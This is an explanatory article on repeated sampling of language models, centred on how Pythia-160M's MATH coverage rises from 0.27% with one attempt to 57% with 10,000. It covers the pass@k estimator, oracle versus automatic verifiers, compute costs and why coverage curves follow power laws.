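# Large Language Monkeys: repeated sampling of small language models, and what its coverage of the MATH benchmark shows

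## Repeated sampling, coverage and verifiers

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Monkeys* that Pythia-160M, a very small language model, gives the correct answer to 0.27% of the problems in the MATH benchmark when it makes one attempt at each. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt is correct for 57% of them.

The second figure comes from repeated sampling, in which researchers give one model the same problem with the same prompt many times and collect the independent attempts. This uses more computation on a problem without training the model further. The meaning of the jump from 0.27% to 57% depends on why the attempts differ and on who or what decides that one is correct.

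### How a language model samples text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. In the standard formula, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, set out, the software divides every score u by a temperature T before applying the softmax, so that token i has the probability

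p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

If there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.6, the setting that Brown and colleagues used on MATH, they are about 82%, 15% and 3%. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

Two attempts at the same problem can differ because the model samples each token at random, and an early difference affects the rest of the attempt because each token depends on the text before it. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, a 200-token attempt has about an 87% chance of including at least one less likely token. In a math solution, that token might change a plus sign to a minus sign or start a different method.

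At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so every attempt gives the same answer and repeating the question doesn't help. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how success changes as the temperature rises from zero, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures from four models. Nearly all problems followed one of two patterns. In the first, the model always succeeds at temperature zero and does worse as the temperature rises. In the second, it always fails at zero, improves up to a single best temperature and then gets worse. Problems with the second pattern are those where random variation can turn certain failure into occasional success.

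Coverage depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) argue that a model solves different hard problems at different temperatures. On one competition problem, their model succeeded in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. That difference alone could be due to chance, since with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024, all 1,024 attempts would fail about one time in seven. But Wu and colleagues also read the attempts and found that none at 0.9 followed the line of reasoning that had worked at 0.7.

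### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the fraction of problems for which at least one attempt passes as correct. The usual measure is pass@k, the expected coverage with k attempts per problem. If a single attempt at problem i succeeds with probability p_i, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all problems. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt.

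Chen and colleagues give three example problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, succeeds with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@1 over the three problems is about 36%. With 100 attempts the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is about 80%.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have different scores at larger k. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that has a 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt with one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model's score rises to 99.9% with ten attempts, while the second's stays at 50% however many attempts are allowed.

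Coverage is informative only within a realistic sampling budget. As Brown and colleagues note, a model that gives every possible text a probability above zero will reach perfect coverage if the number of samples is unlimited. Some sampling methods do not meet that condition. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and gives the others zero probability. Brown and colleagues did not use it on MATH, so no answer was ruled out by such a cut-off.

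Nobody knows the true p_i, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing k attempts once and checking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number N, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Take N = 10 attempts, of which c = 2 are correct, and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 8/15, or about 53%. The final score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

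Chen and colleagues' formula is unbiased. Any particular group of k independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of groups that fail entirely has that value on average. A simpler method takes the observed success rate of 2 in 10 and computes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, but Chen and colleagues show that its estimates are too low on average. It amounts to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one group, which makes the group less likely to include a success.

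When k equals N, only one group is possible, and the formula gives 1 if any attempt was correct and 0 otherwise. This applies to the Pythia figure, since Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem and reported pass@10,000. The 57% is therefore the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, without the smoothing that the estimator provides at smaller k. A problem with one correct answer in 10,000 attempts counts as much as a problem with thousands.

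### Precision and verifiers

Coverage does not measure precision, which Brown and colleagues define as how often one can identify the correct samples in a collection. If only one of 10,000 attempts is correct, a user who picks at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

Work on Codex had already shown this gap. Chen and colleagues tested a further-trained version of Codex on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems, each with unit tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 attempts, it produced at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead selected one of the 100 programs without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%.

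A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate solution. An oracle verifier compares the candidate with the known correct answer, so it can be used to evaluate a model's output but not to solve a problem whose answer nobody knows. An automatic verifier is a program that checks a candidate without the known answer, such as a proof checker that goes through each step of a formal proof or a test suite for code. Higher coverage is directly useful with an automatic verifier, because the program can check the attempts and return one that passes.

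Brown and colleagues scored MATH with an oracle verifier. Their 57% is the share of problems for which someone with the answer key could find a matching answer among the samples. The verifier checked only final answers, so an attempt counts as correct even if its reasoning is wrong or its answer is a guess.

Automatic verifiers also produce false positives, which are wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) manually examined one passing program for each of 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had apparently solved using up to 200 samples per problem. About 30% of the programs were wrong. More samples give a model more chances to produce a wrong program that passes weak tests.

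### The MATH benchmark and the Pythia models

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is 7. Another is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2. A model could easily guess 7 but would be unlikely to guess (1 − √2)/2.

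Each MATH problem comes with a full written solution whose final answer is in a marked box. The original scoring program compares the answer in the model's own box with the reference answer, allowing for differences of format such as 0.5 and 1/2. Because it checks only the final answer, it can easily score thousands of attempts, but it does not assess the reasoning.

The problems are hard for most people. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of them to university students, who had an hour to work by hand. A student who did not like mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The language models of the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The smallest, a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises, scored 5.4%, twenty times the single-attempt score of Pythia-160M. So Pythia-160M is a weak starting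 point even among models of roughly its size.

This is unsurprising, because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built the models to study how language models change with size and over the course of training, not to get the best possible performance. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All the models in the standard series were trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Pythia-160M has about 85 million parameters in its 12 main processing layers, and the rest are in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. It is a base model, which means it was trained only to continue text, without rewards for correct answers or further training to follow instructions.

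### Repeated sampling before 2024

The measure, pass@k, comes from research on code generation. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for translating pseudocode into code, and Chen and colleagues made it widely known in 2021, together with their estimator. Their main Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

For AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming competitions, Li and colleagues drew up to a million programs per problem but allowed themselves only ten submissions, much as a contest penalises wrong entries. They first ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. Thousands could still remain, so they grouped these by how they behaved on newly generated inputs and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Under the ten-submission limit, the best version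 solved 34.2% of the problems in their test. They treat pass@k, which would let all k samples be submitted, as an upper bound on what such a system can achieve.

High coverage on MATH also predates 2024. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported a pass@256 of 84.5% for a model with 62 billion parameters, nearly 400 times the size of Pythia-160M. They inspected samples from problems where only a single attempt had the correct answer and majority voting had failed, and estimated that 30% of these were false positives, with a correct final answer but faulty or incomplete reasoning. After correcting for this, they estimated that the true pass@256 was above 68%. They preferred pass@1 and majority voting as their main measures, partly because false positives distort these measures less.

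The title *Large Language Monkeys* alludes to the infinite monkey theorem, in which a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will almost surely type any given text, including the works of Shakespeare. With a finite number of tries, the odds are poor even for short words. On a typewriter with 50 keys, six random keystrokes spell "banana" about once in 15.6 billion tries, and there is a 53% chance that the word won't appear in the first 10 billion. Language models do not hit keys uniformly at random, and Brown, Juravsky and colleagues call them "smart monkeys at keyboards" in *Monkey Business*, the announcement of their released samples. The target on MATH is also far shorter than a play, and for the problem about the marbles it is a single digit.

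## The 2024 experiment on MATH

Brown and colleagues picked 128 of the 5,000 MATH test problems at random and sampled 10,000 attempts at each problem from each of 13 models. That made 1.28 million attempts per model and 16.6 million in total.

### Prompt, sampling and grading

The prompt for every attempt contained the same few worked examples, taken from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, followed by the problem to solve. In one example, matrices A and B have determinants 2 and 12, and the task is to find the determinant of AB. The solution multiplies the two numbers, puts 24 in a box and ends with a set sentence stating the final answer. A base model such as Pythia-160M only continues text, so the examples lead it to write a solution and end it the same way.

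The experiment used a temperature of 0.6 and limited each attempt to 512 tokens. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* used the same settings when drawing many samples, but measured its single-attempt scores at temperature zero. The 0.27% for Pythia-160M is an average over random attempts, so the model's score at temperature zero could be higher or lower.

For at least one of the larger models, the exact temperature mattered little between 0.4 and 1.0. The experiment's lead author tested six temperatures in a master's thesis, *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025), drawing 1,000 attempts at each of the same 128 problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage was clearly lower at 1.2 and 1.4 than at the other four settings. Nucleus sampling also made little difference unless it excluded half of the total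 probability. The best settings for a model as small as Pythia-160M may be different.

A program from a public toolkit for testing language models graded the attempts. It extracted the answer from the closing sentence and compared it with the reference answer. The attempt passed if the two matched exactly or if another function in the toolkit classified them as equivalent. An attempt that reached the 512-token limit before the closing sentence failed, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point, because the program had no answer to compare.

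The program did not check the reasoning, and many of the attempts that passed on hard problems had reached the right answer by faulty steps. Brown read 37 attempts with correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all at problems the model got right less than 10% of the time, and found correct reasoning in only 10.

### Models and results

The 13 models were the eight Pythia models, Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and three versions of Meta's Llama 3. The Llama 3 versions were the base model with 8 billion parameters and two "Instruct" models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

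Pythia-160M is weak outside mathematics too. Biderman and colleagues report that it scored 19% on ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option school science questions on which random guessing would score about 25%. It scored 51% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would score 50%, and 76% on SciQ, an easier set of science questions.

Pythia-160M had a pass@1 of 0.27% on MATH, so about 3,500 of its 1.28 million attempts ended in the correct answer. These correct answers covered 73 of the 128 problems, or 57%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% (126 problems) with 10,000.

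The table gives approximate coverage for all 13 models, calculated from the curve Brown fitted to each model's results. The average error of these curves on MATH ranges from 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points across the five models whose fit is assessed in the thesis.

| Model | Coverage with 100 attempts | Coverage with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 16% | 59% |
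| Pythia-410M | 23% | 66% |
| Pythia-1B | 26% | 70% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34% | 78% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41% | 82% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 41% | 83% |
| Pythia-12B | 46% | 86% |
| Gemma-2B | 65% | 93% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 91% | 99% |

Pythia-70M solved only about a quarter of the problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Among the strongest models, coverage at 10,000 attempts no longer distinguishes one from another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets about 47% of single attempts right and Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 26%, but both solved 126 of the 128 problems with 10,000 attempts.

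The 82.9% and 98.44% come from the December 2024 version of *Large Language Monkeys*. The September version gave 79.8% and 95.3%. Both figures rose by about 3.1 points, which is four problems out of 128. Drawing new samples would be unlikely to add four problems at both 100 and 10,000 attempts. A change in grading could add them if the earlier program had wrongly rejected correct answers to four problems that the model solves easily, but the figures are not enough to confirm this explanation. For Pythia-160M, Brown's thesis still gives 0.27% and 57%.

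### How precise the 57% is

The 128 problems are a random sample, so coverage over all 5,000 test problems could be higher or lower than 57%. For a coverage of c on n problems, the standard error is

√(c(1 − c) / n) = √(0.57 × 0.43 / 128) ≈ 0.044

or about 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 66%. The experiment therefore leaves some doubt about whether Pythia-160M would cover more than half of the full test set, but none about the size of the jump from 0.27%.

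Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, and the rest from luck in the attempts. The fitted curve makes it possible to estimate how much luck contributes. Suppose a problem has a chance q of remaining unsolved after 10,000 attempts. It then adds q(1 − q) = q − q² to the variance of the number of solved problems. Since q² is the chance that the problem remains unsolved after 20,000 attempts, q − q² is the chance that it is first solved between 10,000 and 20,000 attempts. Summed over all 128 problems, the variance from luck is therefore 128 times the expected rise in coverage over that range.

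If the curve for Pythia-160M continues in the same way beyond the data, it rises from about 59% to 64% over that range. This gives a variance of about 7 in the number of problems solved, or a standard deviation of 2.7 problems. Repeating the 10,000 attempts on the same 128 problems would therefore typically change the 57% by about two points.

The same curve gives about 52% coverage at 5,000 attempts. The 57% therefore depends on how many attempts Brown and colleagues chose to make, and coverage was still rising when they stopped.

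Llama-3-8B-Instruct left only two problems unsolved, so the usual formula for the standard error is inaccurate. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for coverage of about 94.5% to 99.8%.

The experiment can also miss rare successes because the number of attempts is limited. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that with n samples per problem, a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 10%. Some of the 55 problems that Pythia-160M never solved may therefore have success rates only slightly lower than those of some problems it did solve.

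A single success also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. One correct answer in 10,000 attempts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. To measure low rates better, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from each saved version of a model, then continued until it had ten successes or 32,768 samples. On MATH, this came to about 400 million samples.

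### What the attempts cost

Ten thousand attempts by a small model can cost as much as many attempts by a large one. Brown compares the two Llama 3 Instruct models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, that they need to generate their attempts. The approximate cost of processing one token is

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × (P + 2 × L × D × C)

where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, D the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and C the number of tokens in the context so far. The factor of 2 in front is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The term with C covers attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones.

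The total for one problem is

total FLOPs ≈ cost of the prompt + number of attempts × cost of one answer

The prompt counts only once because all the attempts share it.

For these models, the compute needed to generate a token depends mostly on the number of parameters. With 1,000 tokens of context, attention adds only about 3% to the compute for the 8B model and 2% for the 70B model. A token from the 70B model therefore takes almost nine times as much compute as one from the 8B model.

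On MATH, the 8B model has higher coverage than the 70B model at every compute budget that Brown compares, because it needs fewer than nine attempts to match each attempt by the 70B model. According to the fitted curves, the 8B model needs about four attempts to match the coverage of one attempt by the 70B model, about 45 to match ten, and about 520 to match 100.

The 8B model's advantage is largest when the compute budget is small. Ignoring the prompt, one attempt by the 70B model takes as much compute as almost nine by the 8B model. With that much compute, the 8B model's coverage is about 59%, compared with about 47% for the 70B model. With enough compute for 100 attempts by the 70B model, the 8B model leads by only about 93% to 91%.

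Sharing the prompt across attempts helps the 8B model further. Suppose the prompt has 700 tokens and each answer has 250. With the compute the 70B model needs to process the prompt and make one attempt, the 8B model can process the prompt once and make about 30 attempts, which gives a coverage of about 73%.

The result depends on the task. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 70B model is almost always the better use of compute, because the fitted curves imply that the 8B model needs about 50 attempts to match one attempt by the 70B model.

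By the same arithmetic, the 10,000 attempts behind Pythia-160M's 57% took about as much computation per token position as one attempt by a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 10,000 × 160 million = 1.6 trillion parameters. The figure is approximate because looking up a token in Pythia's input table takes almost no arithmetic, while attention adds some.

With the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could make 200 attempts per problem, assuming answers of equal length. Its fitted curve gives a coverage of about 87% at 200 attempts, so Pythia-160M is a computationally inefficient way to reach high coverage on MATH.

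Among the Pythia models, size makes little difference to coverage when compute is equal, because smaller models can make more attempts. The compute Pythia-160M uses for 10,000 attempts is enough for about 3,900 attempts by Pythia-410M or 133 by Pythia-12B. The fitted curves put the six larger models' coverage between 49% and 61% at that amount of compute, compared with 57% for Pythia-160M.

FLOPs are a crude measure of the resources used, as Brown acknowledges. Hardware can often process many attempts at one problem in parallel more efficiently than separate requests, so FLOPs may overstate the resources that repeated sampling needs in practice. They also leave out the work of finding the correct attempt.

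### Comparing coverage with a single attempt

Brown also compares the coverage of the two Llama 3 Instruct models with the single-attempt score of GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model. GPT-4o scores higher when every model has one attempt, but as the Llama models get more attempts, their coverage exceeds GPT-4o's single-attempt score on every task tested with them, including MATH.

In this comparison on MATH, the Llama models have an oracle verifier and GPT-4o does not. GPT-4o's score is how often a user would get the right answer by asking once, but a user of a Llama model would need the answer key to match its coverage. A like-for-like comparison would either give GPT-4o several attempts and the same oracle, or require the Llama models to submit one answer chosen without the oracle.

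The comparison between the 8B and 70B models uses the oracle for both, but a single attempt by the 70B model doesn't need one. The user gets one answer, which is correct about 47% of the time. Four attempts by the 8B model have the same coverage and take less than half the compute to generate, but the user still has to choose among up to four different answers. The 8B model is the better choice only if the user can choose reliably and with little extra work.

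### The released samples and later checks

Brown and colleagues released their samples as a dataset called Monkey Business, together with the scripts that generated and graded them. For MATH, it contains all 10,000 attempts, correct and incorrect, that each of the 13 models made at each of the 128 problems. The dataset also covers 127 grade-school word problems, 140 programming problems and 130 problems in formal proof, though from fewer models. The release leaves out a 128th word problem because its reference answer was wrong.

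A later Stanford release of Brown and colleagues' collection contains all 525 problems with the prompts, the generated solutions and a pass or fail mark for each attempt. Other researchers can use these marks to recalculate coverage for any number of attempts up to 10,000. They can also apply a stricter grader or read the solutions behind the correct answers. Brown and colleagues suggest using the data to train verifiers, study how models might improve from their own samples, and look for patterns that separate correct attempts from incorrect ones.

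*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the Pythia results on MATH to explain the shape of the coverage curves. Jordan Juravsky and Azalia Mirhoseini worked on both this paper and the original, so it was not a fully independent check. Because it reused the same attempts, it also cannot show whether a new set would solve a similar number of problems.

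Modal (2024), a cloud computing company, drew new samples and reports that it replicated the core results. It used a newer model, Llama 3.1, on the HumanEval programming problems and ran about 3,000 tests of the generated programs in parallel. This supports the general finding that coverage rises with repeated sampling, but it does not test the figure for Pythia-160M on MATH.

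## Why coverage rises with the number of samples

For one problem with success probability p, the formula for pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 1,000 attempts to solve on average. The chance that it remains unsolved halves with every 693 attempts, and after 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. Every attempt has the same chance of success, so this drop does not come from the model improving.

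### Why the average success rate is not enough

If Pythia-160M had its average success rate of 0.27% on every MATH problem, coverage would reach 57% after only about 312 attempts per problem:

1 − 0.9973^312 ≈ 0.57

If the model had the same success rate on every problem, its 3,500 or so correct answers would come to about 27 per problem. The chance that any of the 128 problems remained unsolved after 10,000 attempts at each would then be less than one in a billion. In the experiment, coverage reached only 57% after 10,000 attempts, so the success rates must be very unequal. The model solved 73 problems an average of 48 times each and never solved the other 55.

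*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that putting the average success rate into the formula gives an upper bound on coverage. With two or more attempts, coverage reaches this bound only if all problems have the same success rate. Unequal rates concentrate the successes on fewer problems, and extra successes on a problem already solved add nothing to coverage.

### The formula for the coverage curve

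Brown and colleagues looked for a formula that describes the slower rise. They adapted one from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which had used a power law to relate the logarithm of the pass rate on coding problems to the compute spent on training. For coverage c and k attempts per problem, their version is

log(c) ≈ a·k^b

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. Both are negative, because the logarithm of a coverage below 100% is negative and moves towards zero as coverage rises. Schaeffer and colleagues write the same curve with positive numbers:

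−log(c) ≈ a·k^(−b), or c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b))

With this sign convention, e^(−a) is the coverage at one attempt, and a larger b makes −log(c) shrink faster. For Pythia-160M on MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found a = 6.591 and b = 0.280. The table compares their curve with the case where every problem has a 0.27% success rate.

| Attempts per problem | Equal success rates | Fitted curve for Pythia-160M |
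|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 24% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 39% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 61% |

The fitted curve matches the data only roughly. At one attempt it gives half the measured coverage of 0.27%, and at 10,000 attempts it is about four points above the measured 57%, where Brown's own fit gives 59%. At ten attempts the curve is impossibly high, because ten attempts can raise coverage to at most ten times its value at one attempt.

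Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is less exact than the scaling laws for training. The most notable exception was MiniF2F-MATH, a set of competition problems written in a formal language for proof checkers, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not follow the formula closely.

Large Language Monkeys also reports that models from the same family have similar curves. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, the curves look like the same S-shape shifted to the left or right. If one model's success rate on every hard problem is twice another's, it needs half as many attempts to reach the same coverage, so its curve is shifted to the left. In the formula, a shift changes a but not b.

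The Pythia models fit this pattern only approximately, because their values of b range from 0.194 to 0.370. The pattern holds best for pairs with similar values, such as Pythia-160M (0.280) and Pythia-410M (0.286). Because their values of a differ, the larger of these two models needs roughly half as many attempts to reach the same coverage.

### How exponential decay becomes a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues point out a puzzle in the formula. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but −log(c) for the whole benchmark falls much more slowly, as a power of k.

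They plotted the 128 MATH problems separately for seven Pythia models and found the expected exponential decay. This check could hardly have failed, because the standard estimator calculates a problem's whole curve from its number of correct attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a problem has both correct and incorrect attempts, its estimate at one value of k determines its estimates at all the others.

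The solution to the puzzle lies in the distribution of success rates across problems. Let f(p) be the density of success rates, so that the area under f between two rates is the share of problems in that range. The share that remains unsolved after k attempts is

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. Suppose that f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) there, for some positive C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

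1 − pass@k ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b). When coverage c is close to 100%, −log(c) is almost equal to the unsolved share, 1 − c, so −log(c) also falls approximately as k^(−b).

With k attempts, the model solves most problems with success rates well above 1/k and few with rates well below it. If f(p) has the shape above, the share of problems with rates below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b). With b = 0.28, for every ten problems with rates below 1 in 1,000, about five have rates below 1 in 10,000 and about three have rates below 1 in 100,000. The model therefore solves only about half of the remaining problems when it makes ten times as many attempts.

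Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions. If −log(c) falls as k^(−b) for large k, the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero.

The shape of the curve depends on how success rates are distributed across problems. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b equals 1 and the unsolved share after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1). If no problem has a rate below some positive minimum, the unsolved share eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) covers an intermediate case, where the density reaches down to zero but vanishes extremely quickly there, so the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k.

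A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its success rates form a finite list rather than a smooth density. Once k is far above 1/p for the hardest problem the model can solve, the decay must become exponential, so the power law can only describe smaller values of k.

To check their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the Pythia models' success rates. They had to let the upper limit of the distributions vary, because most models' highest success rate was well below 100%, in some cases about 1% or 10%. The exponents from these distributions were close to those fitted directly to the coverage curves. But both estimates come from the same attempts, so neither provides direct evidence about success rates far below 1 in 10,000.

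*DecompRL* (2026) offers another interpretation of the formula. If each problem counts as solved once k reaches its average waiting time, 1/p, the logarithm of the waiting time has a Gumbel distribution across problems. The largest of many random quantities can follow this distribution, so one can imagine that each problem has several kinds of difficulty and that the worst of them sets its success rate. For Pythia-160M, the fitted b implies that waiting times typically vary by a factor of about 100 in either direction. This interpretation helps picture the curve but does not identify what makes the problems hard.

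Researchers do not yet know why a benchmark should have so many problems with tiny success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test either. Benchmark designers may deliberately include a range of difficulty, and researchers may pay more attention to results with a neat pattern such as a power law.

### What more coverage costs

When coverage is close to 100%, halving the share of unsolved problems takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. The factor is 4 if b = 0.5 and 16 if b = 0.25. With b = 0.25, reducing the unsolved share from 8% to 1% takes three halvings, or 4,096 times as many attempts.

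The table gives the factors that follow from the exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted on MATH.

| Model | b | Factor 2^(1/b) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.194 | 36 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.280 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.286 | 11 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.315 | 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.336 | 8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.348 | 7 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.370 | 7 |

At lower coverage, multiplying the number of attempts by this factor halves −log(c), so coverage c rises to its square root. If the curve for Pythia-160M continued, 12 times as many attempts would raise coverage from 57% to about 75%. Halving the unsolved share, from 43% to 21.5%, would take about 20 times as many attempts, or 200,000 per problem.

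The exponent rises with model size in this table. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) finds a related effect in a simplified linear model whose exponent can be calculated, where more training data raises the exponent up to a limit set by the difficulty of the problems. Levi calculates that compute is better used on training until the exponent reaches that limit, and on more attempts afterwards. The Pythia results do not test this prediction, because these models differ in size but were trained on the same amount of text.

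An exponent below 1 also affects how best to divide attempts among problems. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) consider working through a large pool of problems, sampling each one until the model solves it. The average number of attempts per problem is the sum of the shares of problems still unsolved after 0, 1, 2 and more attempts. If these shares fall as k^(−b) with b below 1, the sum is infinite, because a few very hard problems take up most of the attempts. The number of solved problems then grows only as the total number of attempts to the power b. With b = 0.28, ten times as many attempts solve about 1.9 times as many problems.

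Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to give each unsolved problem one attempt in turn and drop it as soon as the model solves it. A problem that the model has failed many times is probably hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on one it hasn't tried. This method needs a verifier that recognizes correct solutions.

### Forecasting coverage from fewer samples

Reliably forecasting coverage at 10,000 attempts from far fewer attempts would save a lot of compute. The standard estimator cannot do this because it works only for values of k up to the number of attempts per problem.

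Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasting methods on the released MATH attempts, among other data. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts with the values from all 10,000.

A common way to predict coverage at larger k is to plot the logarithm of the measured quantity against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this method predicted poorly and sometimes gave coverage above 100%. The plotted points come from the same samples and differ in precision, but standard regression treats them as independent and equally precise. The curve may also not yet follow its final power law at small k.

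Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 90% at one attempt to about 14% at ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives 0.4% at 1,000 attempts, but the true value is 2.6%. The first term is larger at small k but shrinks faster, so by 1,000 attempts the second term accounts for nearly all of the unsolved share.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model the success rates themselves. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, can take many shapes, and has a density that is roughly proportional to a power of p near zero. They choose its two parameters to make the observed numbers of successes as likely as possible, then calculate coverage at larger k from the fitted distribution.

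They also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they derive that the ideal number of attempts on a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the problem's success rate and k is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest at p = 1/(2k), so a forecast for 1,000 attempts benefits most from samples on problems with success rates near 1 in 2,000.

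On MATH, the combined method had the smallest error for almost every sampling budget and value of k. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate the benefit of the new sampling rule from that of the beta distribution. They also had only 10,000 attempts per problem to check forecasts against, so they could not test forecasts that depend on success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

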